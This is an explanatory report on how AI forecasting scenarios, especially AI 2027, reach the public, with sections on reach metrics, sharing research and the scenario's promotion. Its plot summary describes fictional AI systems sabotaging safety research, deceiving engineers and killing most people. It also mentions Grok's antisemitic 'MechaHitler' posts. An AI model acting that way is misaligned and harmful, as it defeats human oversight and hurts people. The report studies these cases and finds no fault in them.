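# How dramatic AI scenarios spread through the media, politics and social platforms

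## What are AI scenarios, and how is their reach measured?

An AI scenario is a story of how artificial intelligence might develop, told event by event. For example, a company releases a new system, a government reacts, and a rival catches up. Researchers, civil servants, bloggers and company heads write them, and since 2025 a few have reached millions of people.

Scenarios predate the current interest in AI, and climate scientists defined them carefully. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate change, distinguished forecasts, which give the outcomes their makers think most likely, from scenarios, which describe a coherent and plausible future without saying how likely it is. Public bodies that write about AI mostly keep to this distinction. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes its stories as tools for testing policy, warns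 that they are "not predictions", and adds that the real future may mix elements of all of them. Such bodies also tend to publish scenarios in sets. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, ranging from a new "AI winter", a slump in progress, to an explosive acceleration. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress.

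*AI 2027* broke with that convention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it on April 3, 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the five said they aimed for predictive accuracy. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. In 2027 China steals the company's leading model, and within about a year AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, someone leaks the warnings to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, the committee decides not to slow down, AI systems that do not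 share human goals come to run both the American and the Chinese economies, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, the American systems turn out to be trustworthy, and humanity survives with very few people holding power.

Scenarios, forecasts and conditional claims answer questions about the future in different ways. Take the question of when AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work, which most people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AI 2027* is a scenario, and it describes a chain of events that leads to AGI in 2027. A forecast gives a probability. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded after the team had revised its views, Lifland said Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. A conditional claim depends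 on an assumption. Lifland expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s, and he said his dates would be significantly earlier if that growth kept its present pace. If growth does slow, that claim will not have been proved wrong, because its condition will not have been met.

People call a scenario dramatic when it centers on a catastrophe, a sudden break or a decisive struggle, and a forecast sober when it is presented as a probability or a survey result. These labels describe form and tone, so either kind of prediction may prove right.

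A forecast date can be a mode or a median. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster who allows for long delays will have a median later than the mode, and so can honestly give two different years for the same event. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, and their later medians became the subject of a long dispute.

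### From the author to the official

Several people or organizations pass a scenario along before it reaches a reader, and any of them can increase its audience or change its content.

Authors make the first choices about what a scenario contains, and likelihood is only one of their criteria. Lifland explained why his team could not just write down the most likely event for each month. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three, yet a story that always takes the likelier branch will never include one. So the team included details they thought improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals the AI ends up with in the story. The team wrote the second ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look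 more certain than they were. Alexander, a well-known blogger, then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The text then reaches its first distributors, who share it with an audience they already have. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he had gone on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's show with his co-author Kokotajlo, hoping his own "celebrity" would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. Organizations do the same with mailing lists. When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, made a video about *AI 2027*, it announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 addresses.

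After that, a post's reach depends heavily on the software platforms use to rank posts, which distributes attention very unequally. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) examined 18,884 posts on X and found that the top tenth received 98.1% of all impressions (an impression is one display of a post on a screen). According to *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), the median post gets half of its views in about 80 minutes, though the study did not follow posts that take off days or months later. An author's fame also matters a lot, because ranking systems use data on who follows whom. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) therefore divides a post's views by its author's number of followers before comparing visibility. By this measure, a million views is low for an account with ten million followers but extraordinarily high for one with five thousand.

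Ranking can alter the content as well as the audience. 80,000 Hours used YouTube's testing tool to compare different titles and thumbnails for weeks after launch, and called this crucial to the result. The wording most people saw was therefore partly the wording that had drawn the most clicks. Payment can have a similar effect. X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) offered a million dollars for one article of at least 1,000 words, judged mainly on how often it appeared in paying subscribers' home feeds.

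Journalists are the next to spread a scenario, or sometimes the first. They shorten the text, give it a new headline and decide whose view it represents, and they can easily make small mistakes in the process. Lifland recalled that his team's forecasting website originally displayed results based on his estimates, with his name beside the graphs. Reporters attributed the numbers to Kokotajlo, who was better known, so the team gave in and put Kokotajlo's estimates on the front page.

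Officials are usually the last to encounter a scenario that has spread among the public first, and many will know it only from a news story or an aide's summary. Some scenarios reach officials directly. GO-Science, for example, wrote its set for civil servants and didn't need a platform to reach them.

The scenarios a typical reader comes across are therefore not representative of all those written, because some scenarios spread more widely than others. A reader may know *AI 2027* well and never have heard that the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations also described futures in which progress stalls. A catalog of published scenarios would not show which ones people see, so learning what picture of the future people are getting requires measuring reach, the number of people who encounter a text.

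### What the numbers count

No instrument measures reach directly. The available figures count different things, and the largest of them usually count the slightest contact.

X publishes a view count under nearly every post. According to X's *About view counts*, a view is any display of the post to a logged-in user, in the feed, in search results or on a profile, so the count doesn't show whether anyone stopped scrolling. A person who sees the post on a laptop and again on a phone adds two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. X's developer documentation likewise warns that impressions are "Not unique".

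Posts that carry video or live audio give a rough idea of how much this matters, because a second, stricter count sometimes exists:

- In August 2024 Donald Trump's account shared a live conversation with Elon Musk, X's owner. TheWrap's *Trump's Elon Musk Interview Gets More Than 95 Million Views* set the 95.1 million views of that post against a live audience that peaked, by different observations, at about 700,000 or just over a million. A peak is smaller than the total who listened at some point, so the true gap was narrower than it looks, but X released no total.
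- A year earlier Trump gave an interview to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and the post reached 235 million views. Mediaite's *Fox News Debate Viewership Blew Tucker's Trump Interview Out of the Water* cited a count of 14.8 million for those who had watched at least two seconds, about 6% of the headline figure.
- Carlson's earlier post announcing the show had 137.7 million views and 28.9 million video views, as the Washington Examiner reported. That is 21%.

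Because the figures range from 6% to 21%, no fixed discount can convert X's view counts into numbers of viewers. No stricter count is publicly available for a long essay posted as text.

Christopher Stanley, an X employee, argued in 2024 that posts reach more people than X's view count shows, because X leaves out people who are not logged in, whereas YouTube includes them. Social Media Today called the comparison "utterly misleading", since X's public number includes every appearance of a post in a feed. Stanley is right that the count omits some readers, and it also leaves out views of posts embedded in other websites. But adding those views would still not show how many people read a post rather than scrolled past it.

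Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because X does not break down its totals. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Researchers therefore have to estimate what users see. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how many posts a user sees in a month as *a* × *r* + *b*, where *r* is the number of posts the user shared the month before and *a* and *b* are constants chosen to fit the model to the data. The formula assumes that people who share more have seen more, which is plausible but still a guess about what a view count is supposed to record. X pays its writers by displays in subscribers' home feeds rather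 than by the public view count, and keeps that tally in a private dashboard.

YouTube long had a stricter definition of a view. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube is changing how it counts views* that a viewer of an ordinary video previously had to press play and watch for 30 seconds. Since August 24, 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even if the video started playing by itself when the cursor passed over it. YouTube (2026) now calls the older measure "engaged views". Hutchinson expected totals to rise "by a lot". A video from 2025 and one from late 2026 with equal view counts have therefore not had equal audiences. YouTube also records thumbnail impressions, which are much closer to views on X but don't count as YouTube views. It records one when at least half of a video's preview image is visible for more than a second. Ranking an X post above a YouTube video by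 "views" compares how often the post was displayed with how often the video was played.

Watch hours are harder to inflate, because someone who watches only briefly adds almost nothing to them. By the end of 2025 the 80,000 Hours video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million watch hours, or a little over nine minutes a view. The average view covered 29% of the video. But the same total could come from many people who left early or from fewer who stayed to the end, and it doesn't show what viewers took away. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. Its staff estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour spent reading the organization's website.

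Website owners measure reach by counting unique visitors. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that "almost a million people" had visited the scenario's webpage within a few weeks of its publication. Such counts generally register browsers or devices, so one person with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. They count someone who closes the page after a paragraph the same as someone who reads both endings and the footnotes. The figure also omits people who got the story from a downloaded copy, a translation or a friend.

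A newsletter's subscriber count includes abandoned addresses and people who delete every issue, and it leaves out people who read forwarded copies. Buying a book is a stronger sign of interest than clicking a link because it costs money, but many buyers never finish the book, and sales figures don't count people who borrow it. A book that sells 100,000 copies may take up more hours of attention than a post with ten million views, but no published figure would show this.

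None of these measures accounts for who the readers are. GO-Science hopes that its scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across the British government. If they do, their assumptions will enter plans and draft rules through perhaps a few hundred people, most of whom will never share a post about them. Those readers can act on the scenarios as part of their jobs, while members of the public can mostly just vote, talk or write to a representative. This is a reason to care more about a small official audience than a large public one, though not a conclusive one, because officials also respond to public alarm, and a scenario that millions have heard of is more likely to reach a minister.

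Officials are also the hardest audience to observe. The main public evidence that a scenario has reached them is a mention in a hearing transcript, parliamentary debate or government report, which anyone can search for by name. Such a search will include legislators who bring up a scenario only to mock it, and will miss advisers who read it in full and use its argument in a memo without naming the source.

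## Why do dramatic stories about the future spread further than sober ones?

People tend to pass on texts that surprise or agitate them, and a dramatic scenario usually does both more than a probability estimate. Researchers have measured this tendency for newspaper articles, political posts, rumors and headlines. None of the main studies looked at texts about AI, so applying their results to AI scenarios is an inference, which is stronger for some findings than for others. The studies also measured different behaviors, and different things prompt people to e-mail an article to a friend, repost a message to strangers or click on a headline.

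### What people pass on

Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral*, followed the home page of the *New York Times* for three months in autumn 2008. Their software recorded 6,956 articles, 20% of which reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Human raters scored 2,566 of the articles for anger, anxiety, awe and sadness, and for how surprising, interesting and useful they were. The researchers then estimated how much each quality changed an article's chance of making the list, allowing for its position on the home page, its length and its author's fame.

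Anger had the largest effect of the four emotions. An article one standard deviation above the average for anger was 34% more likely to make the list, which would turn a 20% chance into about 27%. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness lowered the chance by 16%. Berger and Milkman attribute this to arousal. They argue that anger, anxiety and awe make people readier to act, and so to share, while sadness makes them passive. They tested this on 45 people, who each read one of two versions of a story about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Readers of the more infuriating version rated their willingness to share it at 5.7 out of 7 on average, against 3.4 for the milder one, and reported feeling more worked up.

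In this study, positive articles were shared more than negative ones overall. The articles that scored high on awe included a report of a treatment that had apparently cured an AIDS patient, so a story in which AI ends a disease should spread well too. Useful articles and longer ones were also shared more, so a sober forecast need not be held back by its practical value, nor a scenario like *AI 2027* by its length. But the study covers one newspaper during a financial crash and a presidential election, and its readers mostly shared with friends and relatives. The finding about tone appears to reverse on social platforms, according to a later study titled *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

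Many AI scenarios also have a moral plot, with reckless companies and ignored warnings. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words listed in dictionaries of both moral and emotional terms, such as "hate", and found that each additional one went with about 20% more retweets. In tweets about climate change, only negative words of this kind went with more retweets, while in tweets about same-sex marriage, positive ones went with nearly twice as many and negative ones with fewer. For gun control and climate change, the effect was also stronger among people who shared the author's politics than among political opponents.

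Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tested this finding by applying the same method to six other collections of tweets, and found the effect in only two. In one of those two, about COVID-19, the effect disappeared once they added the original study's controls. They then tested a deliberately absurd explanation: how often the letters X, Y and Z occurred in each tweet. The letters predicted wider spread in four of the six collections, and in five of the six they predicted spread better than moral-emotional words alone did. Very large datasets contain many accidental correlations, and the usual statistical tests do not rule them out.

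Members of the original team responded by repeating the study on 849,266 messages. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) reported a 15% increase in sharing per word, using a preregistered analysis. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found a 12% increase, with a margin of 6% to 19%. The association therefore looks real, though weaker than first reported. Pooling cannot show that the words cause the sharing, because in the observational studies something else may drive both. A shocking event, for example, can make people write more angrily and also share more.

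Counting words is also a crude way to detect a moral message, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the tweets instead, and found that moral content went with more retweets in seven of nine collections, often by much larger margins. The paper is still a work in progress, and its model agreed with human raters less than half the time on which moral value a tweet expressed. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals, but had a weaker or even opposite effect in debates about how institutions are run. Ordinary users gained most from emotional language, while verified and institutional accounts gained little. If the same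 holds for AI, a blogger who casts a chief executive as a villain would gain more from outrage than the OECD would.

Researchers have also linked novelty to sharing. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, all about claims investigated by at least one of six fact-checking organizations. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, after allowing for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Automated accounts didn't explain the gap, nor did follower counts, since people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average.

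To find out why false claims spread further than true ones, the researchers compared both with tweets that some 5,000 users had been shown in the 60 days before they retweeted a claim. The false claims differed more from those earlier tweets, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. Because fact-checkers may pick unusual rumors, three students checked a second sample of 13,240 retweet chains that no fact-checker had covered, and false claims again spread further. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) also found that false rumors about the pandemic were more viral on average than true ones.

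A scenario that spreads is not necessarily false. Nobody can yet fact-check a story set in 2030, so the comparison between true and false stories doesn't apply to it. The finding about novelty applies better. A survey in which the median date for AGI has moved by two years differs little from last year's survey, whereas a story in which AI agents sabotage their own safety research was, for most readers in 2025, unlike anything in their feeds. But Vosoughi and colleagues claimed only that novelty and retweets went together, not that novelty caused the retweets.

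### Clicking is not sharing

Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran commercial experiments in which it showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Such experiments can separate causes from correlations. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of them, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million impressions. One extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and one extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

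Those changes are relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of impressions led to a click, so a million impressions produced about 13,900 clicks, and a negative word would have added roughly 320. The random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than any of the retweet studies. But editors rewrote whole headlines rather than swapping single words, so a gloomier headline may have differed from its rivals in other ways.

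Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, words associated with sadness increased them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Berger and Milkman had found nearly the reverse for e-mailed articles. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because clicking is private, while sharing shows other people what one cares about. A frightening AI scenario might therefore benefit more from readers who want to warn their friends than from an alarming title. However, Upworthy's readers had chosen a site that promised uplifting stories, so they may have had less appetite for fear than other audiences.

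Ranking software can reinforce either habit, because many platforms favor posts that they expect users to click, like or repost. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's software selected for users in early 2023 with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the software selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. X has changed its ranking since then, and the study did not single out posts about AI, but it shows that ranking can make a feed angrier than a chronological feed from the accounts a person follows.

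### How small differences compound

Repeated sharing can turn an effect of 12% or 20% into a much larger difference in audience. Suppose that each reader of a text brings in *R* new readers on average. The first 1,000 readers bring in 1,000 × *R* more, who bring in 1,000 × *R*², and so on. As long as *R* stays below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total comes to about 1,000/(1 − *R*). At *R* = 0.8 that is 5,000 readers. Raising *R* by less than a quarter, to 0.98, increases the total tenfold, to 50,000.

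The same formula gives a rough idea of what the pooled estimate for one moral-emotional word would be worth, if the word really caused 12% more sharing at every step:

| *R* | Total readers from 1,000 | Total if *R* is 12% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,430 | 1,510 |
| 0.60 | 2,500 | 3,050 |
| 0.80 | 5,000 | 9,600 |
| 0.85 | 6,700 | 20,800 |

A small advantage in wording can triple the audience of a text that is already close to sustaining itself (*R* just below 1), but it hardly matters for a text that few people pass on. Above *R* = 1 the formula no longer applies, and the audience grows until no new readers are left or people lose interest.

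True and false news seem to differ in just this way. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed the Twitter data, comparing true and false stories that had reached equal numbers of people. According to Stanford University (2021), the shape of the sharing chains then no longer indicated which stories were true. False stories had seemed to spread in a different, deeper pattern mainly because more of them had grown large. The remaining difference was in how infectious the stories were.

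However, most large audiences do not form through long chains of people passing an item on. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, studied about a billion cases of people sharing news, videos, images and petitions on Twitter. For each popular item, they calculated the average number of steps between any two people in its tree of retweets. This average is about 2 when everybody got the item from one source, and it rises when the item passed along many short links. Popular items spread in both ways and in many mixtures of the two, but the average was typically low, even for very large audiences. *This is Viral*, a summary of the research on Messy Matters, puts the number of truly viral events in the hundreds. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, had earlier studied seven online settings, from messaging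 to games, and found that the great majority of chains ended within one step of the person who started them.

A single broadcast can easily reach more people than a long chain of sharing. If a newsletter sends a text to 100,000 readers and each brings in an average of only 0.3 more, the total is about 143,000. That is nearly three times the total from 1,000 first readers at *R* = 0.98. The decisions of a few podcasters, editors and owners of large accounts may therefore affect how far an AI scenario spreads more than the reactions of thousands of ordinary readers do.

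Drama could still matter if it appealed to those few people, but the sharing studies offer little evidence on that. The little there is points the other way, since Berger and Milkman found that an article's topic, not its emotional content, determined where the *New York Times* placed it on the home page. But newspaper editors in 2008 are a poor guide to podcasters in 2025, who choose their own guests and compete directly for attention. 80,000 Hours has explained why it thinks its *AI 2027* video did well. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns an AI text, but one success without a comparison can't show whether the story or the promotion was responsible.

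### Why stories persuade

Besides being shared more, stories change what readers believe. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that this happens through "transportation", a state in which the events of a story absorb the reader's attention, feelings and mental images. They gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall, then measured how absorbed each student had been. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need tighter supervision, and marked fewer passages as seeming false. Telling readers that the story was fiction made no reliable difference.

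The theory explains why a scenario may persuade people whom an argument would not. Readers following a worried employee through the week of the leak are busy wondering what happens next, so they may be less likely to dispute the premise that AI could escape human control. The theory also suggests that a note at the top saying the story is only one possibility may do less than intended. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, and people who already half believe a story may become absorbed in it more easily. Their story was also short and about a murder, so the findings may not apply to a long text full of computing forecasts. Experiments on AI risk messages mostly test what people believe afterwards, not whether they pass the message on.

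Detail gives stories a further advantage. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to be true. Yet people often judge the more detailed version more likely, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their example describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had campaigned against discrimination as a student. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

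They found the same error among professionals at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the invasion makes the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

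An AI scenario can work on readers in the same way. Take three versions of a prediction, with invented numbers:

1. By 2030 a government orders a leading AI company to stop training new models. Suppose the chance is 10%.
2. It does so after one of the company's AI agents disables a hospital network. If 15% of the futures with such an order include that accident, the chance is 1.5%.
3. An employee then reveals that managers had ignored warnings about the agent. If that happens in 30% of the remaining cases, the chance is 0.45%, or about one in 220.

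The third version is the most convincing because it has a cause, a culprit and a witness, even though it is less than a twentieth as likely as the first.

A skeptic can make the opposite mistake by working out that the full story, including the hospital, has a 0.45% chance and then dismissing the idea of a government stopping an AI company, which has a 10% chance. Many different stories can lead to one outcome, and their chances add up. *AI 2027* deliberately includes details that were judged improbable when it was written, so it can be wrong about nearly all of them and still be right about the danger. The fallacy is also not inevitable. Some people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people made the error in another problem when the question asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description. Asking "in how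 many of 100 futures?" about a scenario's claims might protect its readers in the same way, though that too is an extension from other subjects.

### Two theories of collective alarm

The studies so far concern individual readers. Two older theories of how alarm grows across a whole society were developed for hazards such as nuclear power and toxic waste.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) compares news of a hazard to a signal that passes through a series of stations, including scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. The public's response can then lead to new regulation, falling investment or distrust of an entire industry, and these effects can far exceed the direct damage. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the standard example, since it caused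 no known immediate deaths but badly damaged the nuclear industry. The theory also covers the opposite case, in which a society gives too little attention to a familiar danger such as smoking.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, 1999) focuses on how belief in a danger reinforces itself as it spreads. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each mention makes the danger seem more likely and prompts further mentions. Some people accept the belief because they assume that so many others must know something. Others privately doubt the danger but keep quiet for fear of looking callous or foolish. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this process can deliberately start a cascade. Social media may have added a stage by making counts of likes and shares visible. According to PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies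 moral panics according to new study*, psychologists have proposed that people treat those counts as a sign of which threats deserve their concern.

Both theories fit the spread of AI scenarios, perhaps too easily. Saying that society has amplified a risk assumes that we know how large the risk really is. Statistics on deaths and injuries give some idea of this for familiar hazards, but there are none for the risk that AI escapes human control, and the experts who would have to estimate it disagree widely. Calling the alarm a cascade therefore assumes that it is exaggerated without showing that it is.

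Kasperson's group allowed for risks that people underrate. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a neglected danger, but their main cases are scares they considered overblown, such as the one over Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. A reader can easily conclude that fast-growing fear is a sign of error.

A correct warning would spread in much the same way. In the 1970s Americans turned against aerosol cans after two chemists argued that the gases in them would destroy the ozone layer. The fear spread through newspapers and television to people who could not check the chemistry, and the United States banned most uses of the gases in aerosols in 1978. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

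## How did the AI 2027 scenario reach millions of people?

*AI 2027* launched in April 2025 with a custom-built website, a well-known blogger and a column in the *New York Times*, and almost a million people visited the site within weeks. A YouTube video retold the story in July and eventually passed ten million views. Judging by these figures, a few large channels, including YouTube's recommendations, probably did more to spread the scenario than readers sharing it with one another.

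### A well-prepared launch

The authors had arranged some of the coverage before the scenario was published. In late March, Kokotajlo and Lifland invited the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to their office in Berkeley, where Kokotajlo sketched the route to superintelligence on a whiteboard. Roose's column came out in the week of the launch, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) is a full reprint of it. The column opens with Chinese spies stealing American AI secrets and engineers discovering that their models deceive them. Roose doubted that superhuman programming would lead quickly to general intelligence, and he quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought the forecast lacked scientific grounding. But Roose called the exercise worthwhile, and his column introduced the scenario to a national readership.

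Scott Alexander, who had volunteered on the project part-time since October 2024, began his launch post on Astral Codex Ten with Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had published predictions titled *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander considered them remarkably accurate, though he listed some errors, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Roose also mentioned them, as did 80,000 Hours in July. Few readers could judge the new forecast for themselves, so Kokotajlo's earlier predictions gave them a reason to take it seriously.

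Alexander acknowledged that other writers had already published detailed AI scenarios, but he thought *AI 2027* was more detailed and more thoroughly researched. On its website, a panel beside the text tracks the state of AI as the reader scrolls, and the reader then chooses between two endings. Five research supplements and the code for a set of simulations accompany the narrative. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that designed the site, later claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact. Lightcone had an interest in claiming credit, but many other groups then asked it for similar websites, so they evidently thought the design had helped.

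Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that within a few weeks, 166,000 people had watched the interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Team members had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, which Kokotajlo had left the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly. He also appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. On April 15 he and Lifland discussed the scenario with a legal scholar on a policy podcast. The episode, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), begins with a remark about how much attention the report had already drawn.

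The authors gave skeptics reasons to join in too. They offered bets, and one critic staked $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. They encouraged people to write rival scenarios and answered about ten commentators in a single post. Some of those commentators, such as the election forecaster Nate Silver, had large audiences, who heard about the scenario even when the discussion was critical.

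Lightcone counted about 5 million unique users and 10 million page views on the website in 2025, so roughly four in five users arrived after these first weeks. It also estimated that 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario. That estimate deserves much less trust, because Lightcone showed no calculation for it and was raising money at the time. The two most popular videos together had about 13 million views. The rest would have to come from news stories, smaller videos and social media posts, and nobody has published a count of those.

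### The 80,000 Hours video

*We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) is a video that retells the scenario in about 35 minutes, with expert interviews and a discussion of what people could do about it. 80,000 Hours released it on July 9, 2025, as the first long video on its new YouTube channel, and expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By late December it had 8.9 million, 178 times the top of that range. By March 2026 it had passed 10 million (Messinger and Floyd, 2026, *New Video*).

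The table gives detailed figures for this video and the channel's next one, from Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The second video is about "MechaHitler", a name that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave itself during a series of antisemitic posts in July 2025.

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
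| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The *AI 2027* soundtrack runs just under 35 minutes in the podcast edition from 80,000 Hours. The average view lasted nine or ten minutes, long enough to hear a good part of the story but not to reach the endings, unless the viewer skipped ahead.

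The team got this attention cheaply, spending about $50,000 directly and some 450 hours of staff time over nine weeks. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, put the total lower, at $126,000, because they valued the staff time at less. They also estimated that a dollar spent promoting an existing YouTube video buys about eight minutes of viewing. At that price, 1.4 million hours of viewing would have cost over $10 million.

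The great majority of viewers found the video on YouTube itself, through its recommendations, search results and similar routes. Only 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube, although YouTube may not recognize every link sent in a private message. The newsletter to 500,000 addresses gave the video a start, but its subscribers would have supplied under 6% of the views even if each had watched once. This pattern fits what Goel and colleagues found on Twitter, where even very popular items had mostly spread in a few steps from a large source.

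Messinger noticed that the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time. She took this to mean that the strangers YouTube showed it to liked it even more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. But her team was also testing titles and thumbnails in those weeks, which would have raised the rate anyway.

### Subject, story or production?

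Messinger gave many reasons for the video's success besides the tested titles and thumbnails. Viewers wanted to know how the story ended. The producer came from the film industry and made the video look cinematic, and Floyd, a former actor, was a charming presenter who knew the subject well. The video opened strongly, ended emotionally and cited serious researchers. Messinger also thought *AI 2027* did well as a subject no matter who covered it.

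The second video is a partial test of these explanations. It had the same presenter, a similar style and a slightly larger budget. The science YouTuber Hank Green told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to more people, but Messinger saw no clear effect on its views. A higher share of the people who were shown the video clicked on it, and they watched more of it on average than viewers of the *AI 2027* video did. Yet it got less than a third as many views, and on most days after its release the older video still got more.

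Good production and a likable presenter therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and neither can the story form, because the second video also tells a story. Messinger suspected that the second video had a less emotional ending and gave people less reason to share it. It also lacked the novelty of a channel's first release and had three fewer months to collect views, though interest in both videos had faded by December.

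Other people's videos support the idea that the subject itself mattered. The BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) is an eight-minute film with scenes made with generative AI tools, and Messinger described it as an outlier success for the BBC. Another YouTuber's video about the scenario got 8.1 times as many views as her videos usually get. Messinger chose these examples because they did well, so they don't show how an average video on the subject performed.

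Earlier publicity also helped to produce more. When 80,000 Hours announced its video in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, it told subscribers that the columnist Ross Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo and that Vice President JD Vance said he had read the report. The *New York Times* had published the interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), in May. On August 1 the BBC said the scenario had "spurred many viral videos". By then its popularity had become a reason to cover it, whatever a journalist thought of the forecast. Kuran and Sunstein described a similar process, in which each mention of a danger prompts further mentions.

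The video's effect on viewers is unknown. Of those who rated it, 97.3% liked it, and 35,000 people left comments, some of which complained about fear-mongering, speculation or the way it set the United States against China. These reactions come from people who felt strongly enough to respond, and they don't show whether anyone changed their mind or their plans. When a reader asked what the project was trying to achieve, Messinger replied that her team had not yet chosen a measure of success, and called this its biggest open question.

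### A weak start in Chinese

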